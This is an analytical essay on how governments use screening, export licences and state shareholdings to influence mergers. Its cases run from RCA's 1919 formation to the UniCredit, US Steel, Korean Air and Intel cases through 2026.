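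### The Navy's request to General Electric

At the end of the First World War, GE made the Alexanderson alternator, a large electrical machine that could send radio signals reliably across an ocean. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. According to United States Early Radio History, Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters. GE wanted royalties instead, and Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs.

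The Navy had relied on radio during the war and did not want a British company to control America's links with the rest of the world. Stanford Hooper, a naval officer in charge of radio, warned Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels about the sale, and Daniels recalled Admiral William Bullard to run naval communications. In early April 1919 Hooper and Bullard met GE's executives in New York.

The officers asked GE not to sell the alternators to the Marconi companies, according to a timeline from The College of New Jersey. A participant's account in Radio Broadcast describes Owen Young of GE questioning the officers at length before he became convinced that the sale would be "unpatriotic". Nobody seems to have shown him an order or named a penalty.

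GE still had some reason to fear refusing, because the Navy bought its equipment. The bigger difficulty was that agreeing meant turning away the obvious customer for its alternator, on which it had spent heavily. The solution was for GE to set up an American radio company that would use the alternators. This gave GE a new business in place of the lost sale, which made it much easier to comply.

The new company needed stations, staff and patents, and American Marconi had all of them. American Marconi was the dominant US radio company, but its ownership and management were largely British. Its position was much weaker than GE's because the government controlled several things it needed:

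- The Navy had taken over its high-power stations during the war and still held them. It had also bought many of the company's smaller coastal stations outright.
- The Navy owned some important radio patents. During the war it had also protected manufacturers from patent suits, so that they could use each other's inventions, and that protection was ending.
- Commercial stations needed a federal licence. This was a weaker hold than it sounds, because the Radio Act of 1912 allowed any company incorporated in the United States to apply. The attorney general had advised that officials could not refuse a qualified applicant.

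The stations mattered most because American Marconi could not do much transatlantic business without them, and officials were reluctant to return them to a company with British owners. GE's decision meant that American Marconi could not count on getting the best transmitters even if it recovered the stations. This was a threat to American Marconi, although the Navy had started with a polite request to GE.

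United States Early Radio History calls the government's pressure on American Marconi to sell "extensive". The company held out for only a few months. GE formed RCA in the autumn of 1919, and on 20 November RCA absorbed all of American Marconi's assets, as Hagley's *RCA 100 years!* (2019) recounts. The government still held the high-power stations and returned them to RCA the following year.

American Marconi's managers may have minded the government's forced change of owner less than the British owners did. In June 1915 Edward Nally, who ran the company, had proposed that it organise a joint radio monopoly with GE, the eventual buyer. He became RCA's first president in 1919, and many of his employees, including the young David Sarnoff, moved with him. American Marconi's shareholders received RCA shares.

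RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of its voting shares and required its directors to be American citizens. A government representative could attend board meetings. Today the US government can impose similar terms when it reviews a foreign acquisition, but in 1919 officials had to bargain for them.

The Navy negotiated with GE over a contract for the new radio service, but Daniels, who still wanted the government to own radio, never signed it. RCA therefore went ahead with the Navy's encouragement but without a binding commitment from the government.

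### From patent pool to antitrust case

Combining GE and American Marconi did not bring together all the patents needed to build a good radio. Vacuum tubes, which detected and amplified signals, were a particular problem because their patents were split. American Marconi had owned the patent on an early two-part tube, and the telephone company AT&T had the rights to a better version with a third part. A court had found that the better tube infringed the earlier patent, but the earlier patent's owner had no right to add the third part, so neither side could sell the better tube without the other's permission.

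The Navy wanted the tubes and in January 1920 urged GE and AT&T to settle their differences. AT&T joined a cross-licensing agreement with GE and RCA that year. In 1921 they were joined by the electrical company Westinghouse and the fruit importer United Fruit, which used radio to direct its ships. The members could now use each other's inventions, and they also divided up the market. For example, GE and Westinghouse would make radio receivers and RCA would sell them.

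This arrangement began as a way to send messages overseas. As commercial broadcasting grew, companies that wanted to make home radios needed patents from the pool. The Federal Trade Commission opened a case against the members in 1924, but it came to nothing. In May 1930 the Justice Department sued them for restraining competition. A settlement in November 1932 required GE and Westinghouse to give up their RCA shares and made the patent licences non-exclusive.

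The Navy's encouragement had not exempted the companies from antitrust law. Like the airlines that attended the postmaster general's meetings in 1930, RCA's owners had done what one part of the government wanted and later had to answer to another for it. But they kept the benefits for more than a decade, and RCA was still a large company after the separation. A board that considered only the antitrust case would have underestimated what GE gained by agreeing.

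### Chip export licences since 2025

The US government now uses export licences more directly as a bargaining tool. In April 2025 it told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

That August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Refusing would have made little commercial sense. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make and deliver, the company earns $50 before the 15% charge and $35 after it. Without a licence it earns nothing, so it should accept any charge below $50, even if it thinks the government has no right to ask for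 one.

The government's right to ask for the charge was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. But the companies that would have paid the charge also wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the government decided to collect the money through a 25% tariff instead, which the importer would pay when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States for testing before going to China. This looks more like an import duty than an export tax, although its purpose is much the same. The licensing rules also limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and required exporters to certify that American customers would still have enough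 chips.

The agreements initially raised little money because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million of these chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million. The value of an export licence to a company therefore depends partly on whether foreign customers will buy its products.

The US government has also used chip exports to get investment. The United Arab Emirates wanted large numbers of American AI chips for its data centres, and in a 2025 agreement it promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

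None of these agreements required a merger. The government got a share of revenue, limits on sales and promises of investment, all of which cost the companies or their customers much less than giving up their independence. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. If Nvidia's owners expected a merger to cut the company's value by a fifth, they would rather lose the Chinese market, even if they were certain the government would carry out its threat.

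Withholding an export licence would be a much stronger threat against a company that earned most of its money abroad. It puts less direct pressure on a frontier AI developer that trains and runs its models in the United States, because the developer doesn't need an export licence for chips it uses there. The developer also doesn't need the equivalent of a banking licence to train a model, although some proposals would create one.

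## Can national security screening decide which companies combine?

Investment screening lets a government block a buyer, but only once a buyer has come forward. In 2025 Italy used this power against UniCredit, one of the country's two largest banks, which then gave up its bid for a smaller rival, Banco BPM. The government reportedly wanted Banco BPM to combine with Monte dei Paschi di Siena (MPS) instead. By early December 2026 two attempts to arrange that merger had failed, and each bank had an offer from another bidder.

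### How a review works

The American screening body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law better known for letting the president require companies to put defence orders first. Italy's screening law, known as golden power, dates from 2012. Unlike a golden share, it applies even to companies in which the state has no stake.

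| | CFIUS | Golden power |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign buyer gains control of a US business, or a smaller stake in some companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data | A purchase or major company decision in a strategic sector. In some sectors, including banking, the buyer can be Italian |
| Time limit | 45 days for a review and 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, then 15 for the president | 45 days from notification, with pauses while the government waits for information |
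| Remedies | Conditions, a ban, or a forced sale after the deal closes | Conditions or a veto, with fines of up to twice the deal's value |
| Appeal | Courts can review the procedure but not the president's decision | The Lazio regional administrative court, then the Council of State |

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but skipping one is risky because the committee can examine an unreported deal years after it closes. Companies that run out of time often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the review period. Presidents seldom ban a deal, because the buyer usually accepts conditions or abandons the deal first.

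A company that fights a ban in court may win very little. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm sites near a Navy training area in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but the court did not give the sites back.

Italian judges can go further and annul a condition. The Italian law can also apply to deals between two domestic companies. De Falco (2025), in *Il golden power sotto la lente della Commissione UE*, points out that both UniCredit and Banco BPM were Italian. CFIUS has no authority over a merger between two American-owned companies.

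### What happens when a government removes a bidder

Suppose a company is worth 100 to its owners if it stays independent. Bidder A would pay up to 120 for it and bidder B up to 110. Bidder C, the government's favourite, would pay only 90. In an open auction, A wins by paying slightly more than 110. If the government bans A, B can buy the company for a little over 100. If it bans B as well, C is the only bidder left, but the owners won't sell for 90, so they keep the company.

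C can succeed only if it offers more or if the company's value on its own falls below 90, perhaps because the company is running out of money. Removing bidders therefore puts strong pressure on a company that has to sell, but little on one that can carry on alone.

The government can remove A without a formal ban. A expects to gain about 10 by paying 110 for something it values at 120, so it will withdraw if the government imposes conditions that cost it more than 10.

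### Rome's conditions for UniCredit

UniCredit announced its offer for Banco BPM, worth about €10 billion in shares, on 25 November 2024. Earlier that month the Italian state had sold 15% of MPS, which it had rescued in 2017, and Banco BPM was one of the buyers. Many people saw the sale as the start of a third large Italian banking group, alongside UniCredit and Intesa Sanpaolo. Zazoom's *Il terzo polo bancario si avvicina ma sarà a guida francese* (2026) reports that the government had hoped for such a group under Italian leadership. This does not prove that the hope motivated what the government did next.

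On 18 April 2025 the government approved the takeover, but only if UniCredit met several conditions. The main ones were:

- It had to stop operating in Russia.
- For five years it could not reduce the ratio of its loans to its deposits in Italy.
- It had to maintain its lending to large Italian projects.
- Anima, an asset manager that Banco BPM had just bought, had to keep up its investments in Italy.

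The second condition would have limited how UniCredit could run its ordinary business. A bank with €100 billion of deposits and €80 billion of loans has a loan-to-deposit ratio of 80%. If its deposits grew to €110 billion, it would have to lend €88 billion to maintain that ratio, even if it could not find enough good borrowers.

Russia was a bigger problem because UniCredit needed a buyer and the approval of the Russian authorities to leave. If it bought Banco BPM and then failed to leave Russia in time, it could be fined up to about €20 billion, twice the value of the deal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit TAR upholds part of golden power appeal*, UniCredit called the conditions "extremely burdensome, certainly not proportionate" and complained that they amounted to government surveillance of its business policy.

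### A partial victory that came too late

UniCredit challenged the decree in the Lazio court, which ruled on 12 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *UniCredit to Take ‘Timely’ Steps on BPM After Court Ruling* (2025) reports that the judges annulled two conditions and upheld two. The annulled conditions concerned the loan-to-deposit ratio and project lending, according to Particle News' *EU Flags Italy’s Golden Power Conditions on UniCreditBanco BPM Deal*. The judges upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima. UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, had already said that such demands could stop the takeover.

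The ruling also caused a new delay. UniCredit said the government would have to issue another decree, according to Reuters' *Court scraps some of Rome's demands in UniCredit's BPM bid* (2025). UniCredit's offer expired on 23 July, 11 days after the judgment.

The European Commission objected to the decree too. It had cleared the merger on competition grounds in June, with its own conditions. In July it sent Italy a preliminary warning that the decree might break EU law (Stolton and Sirletti, 2025, *EU warns Italy over meddling in UniCredit’s Banco BPM takeover*). Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission decides whether the largest mergers can proceed. National governments can add only proportionate measures that protect a legitimate interest, such as public security or the soundness of banks. Without these limits, any member state could undo the Commission's approval by attaching conditions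 that no buyer would accept.

UniCredit withdrew its offer on 22 July and blamed golden power, according to Fortune's *UniCredit withdraws offer to buy rival Banco BPM, blaming Italy’s government* (2025). The government's conditions were probably the main reason, but UniCredit had also originally offered a premium of only about 0.5% over the market price, and Banco BPM's board opposed the bid. Even without a decree, the bid might have failed unless UniCredit had paid more.

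UniCredit appealed in November 2025, when the deal was already dead. Bloomberg Law's *UniCredit Appeals Ruling Over Italy’s Demands for Banco BPM Deal* (2025) reports that the bank wanted to clarify the rules for future mergers and protect itself against complaints from investors. It later dropped the appeal, and the Council of State closed the case in a decree published on 28 May 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*, the state's lawyers had explained that the conditions were specific to this deal, so they should not set a precedent.

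That left the Commission's two cases against Italy. It began the wider one, against the golden power law, in late 2025, and Italy replied in January 2026. On 1 December 2026 the Commission was still studying the reply, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported, and its case about the UniCredit conditions was also still open. Even if Italy eventually loses both, the government will have kept UniCredit from combining with Banco BPM for well over a year.

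### The merger the government didn't get

With UniCredit gone, Banco BPM was free to combine with MPS. On 7 June 2026 it proposed a "merger of equals". Intesa responded the next morning with its own €30.6 billion offer for MPS (Chaperon, 2026, *Le grandi manovre delle banche italiane*).

Banco BPM gave up on the merger around the start of August, partly because its largest shareholder, the French bank Crédit Agricole, did not support it. MPS then tried to buy Banco BPM to avoid being taken over by Intesa, but that also failed. On 9 November Crédit Agricole proposed merging Banco BPM with its own Italian subsidiary, according to Il Post's *Crédit Agricole ha proposto a Banco BPM di fondersi* (2026). Crédit Agricole's stake would rise from 29.6% of Banco BPM to about 45% of the combined bank.

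Screening gave the government no way to overcome these obstacles. It could not make Crédit Agricole vote for the merger with MPS or make MPS's shareholders ignore a rival offer. It could have attached difficult conditions to Intesa's bid, but on 4 December it decided not to use its powers, according to Sky TG24's *Palazzo Chigi non esercita golden power sull'Opas di Intesa per Mps* (2026). Either ministers no longer cared as much about a third Italian group, or they thought another fight was not worth it.

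Intesa had met most of its resistance from the competition authority. Il Post's *L'Antitrust ha autorizzato l'operazione con cui Intesa Sanpaolo prova a prendersi MPS* (2026) reports that Intesa had already promised to sell 635 of MPS's 1,500 branches, and the authority told it to sell more. MPS's shareholders have until January 2027 to decide on the offer.

Crédit Agricole's proposal still needs golden power clearance. Scotti (2026), in *Banco Bpm, il capolavoro al contrario del governo*, mocks the government for stopping an Italian buyer and getting a French one. This is a little unfair, since Crédit Agricole was already a large shareholder when UniCredit made its bid. But the government removed the strongest Italian competitor for the bank, and it must now decide whether to obstruct Crédit Agricole too. Zazoom's *Crédit Agricole-Bpm cambio di rotta Ora la premier evoca il golden power*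 (2026) reports that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has raised the possibility. Teleborsa's *Morningstar DBRS* (2026) reports that the rating agency expects more caution this time.

Banco BPM can wait to merge. In November its chief executive, Giuseppe Castagna, said the bank felt "very fit" on its own too, according to il Giornale's *Bpm frena sull'Agricole* (2026). He may have been bargaining for a better price, but the bank had managed without a partner for more than a year after UniCredit withdrew its bid.

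### Broadcom and Qualcomm

The US government has used screening to keep a company independent. In late 2017 Broadcom, a chipmaker legally based in Singapore, made an unsolicited offer for its American competitor Qualcomm. The offer was eventually worth about $117 billion. Qualcomm's board refused, so Broadcom asked the shareholders to elect six new directors to the 11-member board at a meeting on 6 March 2018.

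Qualcomm had quietly asked CFIUS in January to look at the bid. Two days before the meeting, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone it for 30 days. The committee worried that Broadcom would cut research spending to raise profits, which could let the Chinese company Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile technology.

Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States, which would have made it an American buyer and probably put the bid outside the committee's jurisdiction. On 12 March, before the move was complete, President Trump banned the takeover and any equivalent deal. He also disqualified all 15 of Broadcom's nominees for director. Broadcom withdrew its offer two days later and became an American company in April.

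The order mainly helped Qualcomm's existing directors, who might have lost the shareholder vote, and did not push the company towards anyone else. A board that dislikes a foreign bidder can therefore turn to the screening authority for protection, and in that case the government and the company want the same thing.

### The golden share in US Steel

In August 2023 US Steel rejected an offer of about $35 a share from Cleveland-Cliffs, an American competitor. That December it agreed to sell itself to Japan's Nippon Steel for $55 a share, or $14.9 billion including debt. The steelworkers' union, which had supported Cleveland-Cliffs, opposed the sale to Nippon Steel.

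CFIUS could not agree on whether Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel threatened national security, and President Biden banned it on 3 January 2025. Within two weeks the head of Cleveland-Cliffs was talking publicly about an "all-American solution", and the press reported that his company might offer a price in the high $30s per share. This was about as good an opportunity for a domestic merger as screening can create. The government had removed the highest bidder, a domestic competitor was interested, and US Steel's chief executive had warned that the company might close mills without Nippon's money.

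US Steel still didn't sell to Cleveland-Cliffs. It sued alongside Nippon and waited for the new administration. Trump ordered a second review in April and allowed the purchase on 13 June, provided the companies signed a national security agreement. The deal closed five days later at the original price.

Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028 and gave the government a golden share. The government paid nothing for the share and gets no dividend from it, but under its terms US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or cut the promised investment. The president can also veto some plant closures and purchases of American competitors.

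In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the president would use the veto.

Nippon had good reason to accept these terms, since it wanted the American mills and would have owed US Steel $565 million if the deal had collapsed. A buyer that wants a company badly enough will give the government a lot of control in return for permission. But this control is mostly the power to block decisions. The golden share lets the president stop US Steel from buying a competitor but doesn't let him force it to buy one.

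### Were the security concerns real?

The strongest security argument in these cases concerns UniCredit's Russian business. The European Central Bank, which supervises large banks in the euro area, shared this concern and had told UniCredit in 2024 to reduce the risks from its Russian operations. CBA's *Golden Power* (2025) notes that the Lazio court treated "economic security" as part of national security and upheld the overall legal framework.

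However, the decree required UniCredit to leave Russia only if it bought Banco BPM. Once UniCredit withdrew its bid, the decree no longer required it to leave, and the government had solved none of the problem it had identified. The best defence of the decree is that ministers can use golden power only when there is a deal, and that the takeover would have put more Italian savings in a bank with Russian business.

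The condition on Anima is harder to defend. It would have kept Italian savings invested in Italy, which helps a government that has to sell a lot of bonds. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, defended the intervention as a whole by calling the banking system a strategic asset that Italy could regulate "as it sees fit", according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit*. If that justification is enough, a government can treat almost any large bank merger as a security matter.

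The American decisions have similar weaknesses. Qualcomm's research mattered to the country's position in 5G, but an American owner could have cut it just as deeply, and CFIUS would have had no power to object. US Steel's buyer came from an allied country, and two presidents reached opposite decisions on the deal within six months. Supporters of the second decision can reply that the golden share dealt directly with the risk that a foreign owner would reduce American steel production.

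A government can have both a sincere security concern and a favourite buyer, so proving one doesn't disprove the other. It is more informative to ask whether a condition would reduce the stated risk, and whether the government would impose it on a buyer it liked.

### Does screening compel mergers?

Screening didn't force a company to merge with a partner it didn't want in any of these cases. Banco BPM and Qualcomm stayed independent, and US Steel got the buyer it had chosen. All three could survive without an immediate sale, although US Steel's managers claimed its future without Nippon would be bleak.

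The result could be very different for a company with only weeks of cash left. If the government banned every rescuer but one, it would in effect be threatening the directors with bankruptcy unless they accepted that one.

Because CFIUS screening can remove only foreign bidders, it favors American buyers, and those with the most to gain are often the target's direct competitors. Competition authorities are most likely to oppose mergers of this kind. A government that wanted US Steel to combine with Cleveland-Cliffs, for example, would have had to keep Nippon Steel out and then persuade its own antitrust officials to accept a much more concentrated steel industry.

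## Does a state shareholding give the power to merge companies?

A government that owns shares in a company can vote for a merger, which a screening authority can't do. But unless it holds a majority, it can block a merger much more easily than it can bring one about. France, which owned about 15% of Renault in 2019, helped to end a proposed merger with Fiat Chrysler and never got a full merger with Nissan. South Korea's state development bank was more successful when it bought about a tenth of Korean Air's parent company, which then took over Asiana Airlines. But the bank's money mattered more than its votes, and those votes could also decide between two quarrelling groups of shareholders.

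### What each size of stake allows

The rules differ between countries and companies, but the general pattern is similar.

| Share of the votes | What the holder can usually do |
|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | Demand a shareholder meeting. The minimum is generally 3% in South Korea and 5% in Britain, while in Delaware it depends on the company's own rules |
| More than a quarter or a third of votes cast | Block a special resolution, the type of vote that major decisions require. It needs 75% support in Britain and two-thirds in France, Japan and South Korea |
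| More than half of votes cast | Choose and remove directors |
| Two-thirds or three-quarters of votes cast | Pass a special resolution, including one that approves a merger |

Many small shareholders never vote, so a stake often carries more voting power than its size suggests. Suppose the owners of 60% of a company's shares vote, and a merger needs two-thirds of the votes cast. A shareholder with just over 20% of the company can block the merger alone, but needs the support of holders of almost another 20% to pass it.

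A Delaware company's board must approve a merger before the shareholders vote on it, so a government with 60% of the shares would have to replace any directors who refused. The new directors would also owe duties to the other shareholders, who could sue if the terms favoured the state. The other company's board and owners would have to agree too, as would the competition authorities. The government would therefore have to succeed at every stage to complete a merger, although it could block one at any stage.

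Most of these obstacles disappear if the state controls both companies. When China combined its two main train makers, CNR and CSR, in 2015, the state already controlled both, so it was mostly reorganising its own property.

### The bank behind Korean Air's takeover of Asiana

Asiana was in serious trouble by September 2020, when a property developer, HDC, abandoned a plan to buy it during the pandemic. A state fund approved 2.4 trillion won of support, according to Asia Economy's *Asiana Airlines Ultimately 'No Deal'*. *Korean flag carriers eye tie-up as policy lender backs $1.62 billion deal* reports that the Korea Development Bank, Asiana's main creditor, then approached many possible buyers. One was Hanjin KAL, the holding company that controlled Korean Air.

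Hanjin KAL's chairman, Cho Won-tae, faced an attempt by his sister, an activist fund called KCGI and a construction company called Bando to take control of the group. Together, the three owned more shares than his side did.

In November 2020 the bank agreed to put 800 billion won into Hanjin KAL. It would pay 500 billion for new shares and 300 billion for bonds that it could later exchange for shares, according to ch-aviation. The new shares would give it 10.6% of the company. Hanjin KAL would use the money to take part in a 2.5 trillion won share issue by Korean Air. Korean Air would then put 1.8 trillion won into Asiana, mostly by buying new shares, according to Jo in *Industrial Bank Invests 800 Billion KRW in Hanjin KAL*. The bank's money therefore supported a purchase more than twice as large, with Korean Air's other investors providing much of the rest.

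The deal also changed the fight for control. If one side has 46% of a company and the other 41%, and the bank buys new shares equal to 10.6% of the enlarged total, the two sides' stakes shrink to about 41% and 37%. The bank can then give the larger side a majority or put the smaller side well ahead. Cho was on the smaller side, so he had much to gain from the bank's support.

Jo (2020) reports in *Investment in Hanjin Kal is Not to Protect Current Affiliate's Management Rights* that the bank denied it was protecting Cho's control. But the bank did require him to pledge all his Hanjin KAL shares as security and agree to step back from management if the integration went badly, according to Jo's *KDB Industrial Bank "Pursuing Aviation Industry Restructuring"*. *Hanjin KAL and KDB Sign Investment Agreement*, by Seongpil Cho, lists seven obligations on the company, including one that let the bank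 nominate three outside directors.

Still, the bank could have supported the takeover without changing the balance of votes, for instance by lending the money. KCGI asked a Seoul court to stop the share issue, arguing that existing shareholders could have bought the new shares instead. The court refused on 1 December 2020. It accepted that the company had a genuine business reason for the deal, so the benefit to Cho did not make the issue unlawful. A year later, KCGI and Bando signed an agreement with the bank to avoid management disputes and support the integration, according to Asia Economy's *Korea Development Bank Joins Hands with Major Hanjin KAL Shareholders*.

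Of the four degrees of coercion, Korean Air's side faced an inducement. Hanjin KAL could have refused the bank's money, although Cho might have lost his job. Asiana had much less choice because it depended on its creditors and the state fund. Daum's *KDB says Hanjin KAL funding on the up and up* quotes the bank's chairman, Lee Dong-gull, as warning that Korea's airlines "will be destroyed" if they continue as they are. He was defending a controversial deal, but the warning was not absurd when so few people were flying.

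Foreign competition authorities delayed the takeover for longer than the shareholders did. Korean Air needed clearance in more than a dozen jurisdictions, and some demanded large concessions. To satisfy the European Union, it helped a smaller Korean airline, T'way, start flying four European routes, and it agreed to the sale of Asiana's cargo business. In Britain, it made Heathrow landing slots available to Virgin Atlantic. The deal closed in December 2024, four years after the bank announced it, and Asiana became a subsidiary of Korean Air.

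### Why the shipbuilders' merger failed

The same bank had a much larger stake in Daewoo Shipbuilding, at more than half of the shares. In 2019 it agreed to transfer them to Hyundai Heavy Industries in return for shares in Hyundai's shipbuilding group. Since it controlled Daewoo and Hyundai wanted the deal, the bank didn't need to win over a hostile board at either company.

The European Commission nevertheless prohibited the merger on 13 January 2022. It objected that the combined company would dominate the market for large ships that carry liquefied natural gas. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2022) adds that the companies did not formally offer any remedies.

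Both shipbuilders were Korean, but European buyers had placed almost half of all orders for these ships over the previous five years, according to *Shipbuilding Mega-Merger Blocked* (Schuler, 2022). Ignoring the decision would have put that business at risk.

The airlines could reduce the harm to competition by giving routes to other carriers. This was harder for the shipbuilders, because their merger was partly meant to reduce competition. *Hyundai Heavy, DSME merger falls through on EU veto* (Hwang and Kang, 2022) describes an industry that price competition had weakened and that Seoul had spent three years trying to restructure. If Hyundai had sold enough shipyard capacity to satisfy the Commission, it might have created another competitor and lost much of the benefit of merging.

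The bank then found a different buyer, the Korean conglomerate Hanwha, which did not already build large commercial ships. Hanwha took control of Daewoo in 2023. The South Korean government's majority stake had let it choose who bought the company, but only from buyers that foreign authorities would accept.

### Renault's largest shareholder

Fiat Chrysler, the company that emerged from Chrysler's rescue, proposed a merger of equals with Renault in May 2019. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, supported it on conditions that included no plant closures and the survival of Renault's alliance with Nissan. France also wanted more control over the merged company than Fiat Chrysler's main shareholder would accept, according to DW's *Fiat Chrysler ends merger talks with Renault*. The demand is understandable, since France's 15% stake in Renault would have become about 7.5% of the merged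 company.

By 5 June Renault's board was close to approving the deal, Ebhardt (2019) reported. An anonymous source told Donadieu and Bontemps (2019) that the only directors not in favour were an employee representative and two from Nissan, who abstained. But the state's representatives asked the board to postpone the vote because Le Maire wanted to discuss the deal on an upcoming visit to Japan, before another meeting the following Tuesday. Fiat Chrysler withdrew that night and blamed "political conditions in France".

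The state had not formally vetoed the merger. French officials said they needed only a short delay to get Nissan's explicit approval, and they called the withdrawal hasty. But Fiat Chrysler had already seen the government's demands grow over ten days, and the state would have remained a shareholder after the merger. The state had only two seats on a much larger board, so its influence came mainly from Fiat Chrysler's expectation of further trouble.

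Obstructing the merger also reduced the value of the state's own holding, as Renault's shares fell by nearly 7% the next day. Fiat Chrysler went on to merge with Renault's French competitor PSA. A French state bank was also a large shareholder in PSA, so Fiat Chrysler could evidently accept the French state as a co-owner on the right terms.

France had less success with Nissan. Renault owned 43.4% of Nissan and Nissan owned 15% of Renault, according to the BBC's *Fiat Chrysler withdraws bid for Renault*. French officials had pressed for years to make the alliance permanent. Renault proposed a full merger in spring 2019, but Nissan refused.

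Renault's stake allowed it to block a merger between Nissan and another company, since that would need two-thirds of the votes cast. But Renault could not push through its own merger with Nissan unless many other shareholders agreed. Under Japanese law, Renault would also lose its votes in Nissan if Nissan raised its stake in Renault to 25%. The French state owned 15% of Renault, which gave it an indirect interest of only about 6.5% in Nissan.

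State ownership may even have made a merger less likely, because Nissan's managers did not want the French government as a major shareholder. Le Maire seems to have recognised this. After the Fiat Chrysler deal collapsed, he said France was willing to reduce its Renault stake, according to European Sources Online's *Fiat Chrysler withdraws merger offer for Renault* (2019). In 2023 Renault and Nissan moved further apart by agreeing to limit each company's voting rights in the other to 15%.

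### How the US government became Intel's largest shareholder

On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about a tenth of its shares. According to Fortune (2025), Trump said Tan had come to the meeting hoping to save his job and "ended up giving us $10 billion".

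Court documents have since shown how the government put its case to the board. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the directors could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors did not find the proposed terms attractive, according to the board's minutes, but they approved the deal two days later.

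In return, Intel received $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the directors and the Commerce Department in April 2026, alleging that the board had given in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of grants. The agreement partly supports them, because it also freed Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

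The government used leverage it already had to get its Intel shares, and the agreement it signed gives it little extra power over a merger.

### What the Intel agreement allows

The US government's stake in Intel is passive. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights. The stake also carries no veto like the one provided by the golden share in US Steel. The full agreement, in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), requires the Commerce Department to vote for every nominee and proposal the board recommends and against any it does not.

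If Intel's directors wanted a merger, the government would therefore normally have to vote for it. With the government's 9.9% of the shares committed, the directors would need votes from about 44.5% of the remaining shares to reach a majority of the total. If the government were free to vote against the merger and did so, the directors would need about 55.5%.

If Intel's directors opposed a merger, the government would have to vote with them. It also couldn't back an outside investor who wanted to replace them with directors more open to a deal. Semafor points out that such voting agreements could greatly hinder activist investors, who need every vote they can get. The stake therefore strengthens Intel's current leadership, and officials who wanted a merger would still have to persuade the board.

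The government can, however, vote as it likes on a proposal that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is vaguely worded, so officials could probably use it to oppose a sale to a foreign buyer they distrusted. It would be much less useful for forcing a merger, because Intel's directors would still have to approve the deal first.

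The government also cannot easily pass its shares to a favoured buyer. It had to keep them for a year, and can now sell them only through offerings to a wide range of investors. Intel can still merge with another company, as long as the successor takes over Intel's duties under the agreement.

These limits apply to the government only as a shareholder, so they don't stop it from using tariffs, contracts or export licences to pressure Intel. The Commerce Department can also change the agreement without Intel's consent if a new federal law requires it, so Congress could remove the voting restrictions. Intel warned investors that the government's stake, combined with its other powers, might limit future deals and discourage potential partners.

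### Customers for Intel, but no merger

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had used its shares to arrange a merger for Intel. It had helped Intel find customers instead. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in August 2025 Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged Apple to use Intel's factories while Apple was trying to avoid a 100% tariff on imported chips. Apple got an exemption after promising large investments in the United States, and almost a year later Trump announced that Intel would make some of Apple's chips.

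Nvidia and SpaceX also made deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. In April 2026 Intel joined Terafab, a chip manufacturing project started by SpaceX and Tesla, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel joins Elon Musk’s Terafab chip manufacturing initiative* (2026). None of these deals put the companies under one owner. The government pressured Apple through the tariff, which it could have threatened without owning any Intel shares.

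The stake does give the government a financial reason to help Intel. Intel sold new shares at $95 each in August 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Intel Corp — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). At that price, the government's full allocation of 433 million shares would be worth about $41 billion, over four times what it paid. Officials also seem to be closer to the company than a passive shareholder normally is. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept in regular contact with Intel's executives and closely followed the company's manufacturing progress.

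The closest thing to a government-arranged merger came before the government had a stake in Intel. In early 2025 the administration was reportedly trying to broker a deal for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to run Intel's factories, according to Axios' *Trump demands Intel CEO resign, alleging conflicts over China ties* (2025).

The 2025 agreement would make one version of that deal much more expensive. If Intel's share of its contract manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. This would have cost the other shareholders roughly $1.2 billion when Intel's shares were worth about $25, and would cost them about $18 billion at $95. But the government doesn't have to buy the shares, so it could penalize a sale of the factories it disliked and not one it had arranged.

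## What does setting aside competition law achieve?

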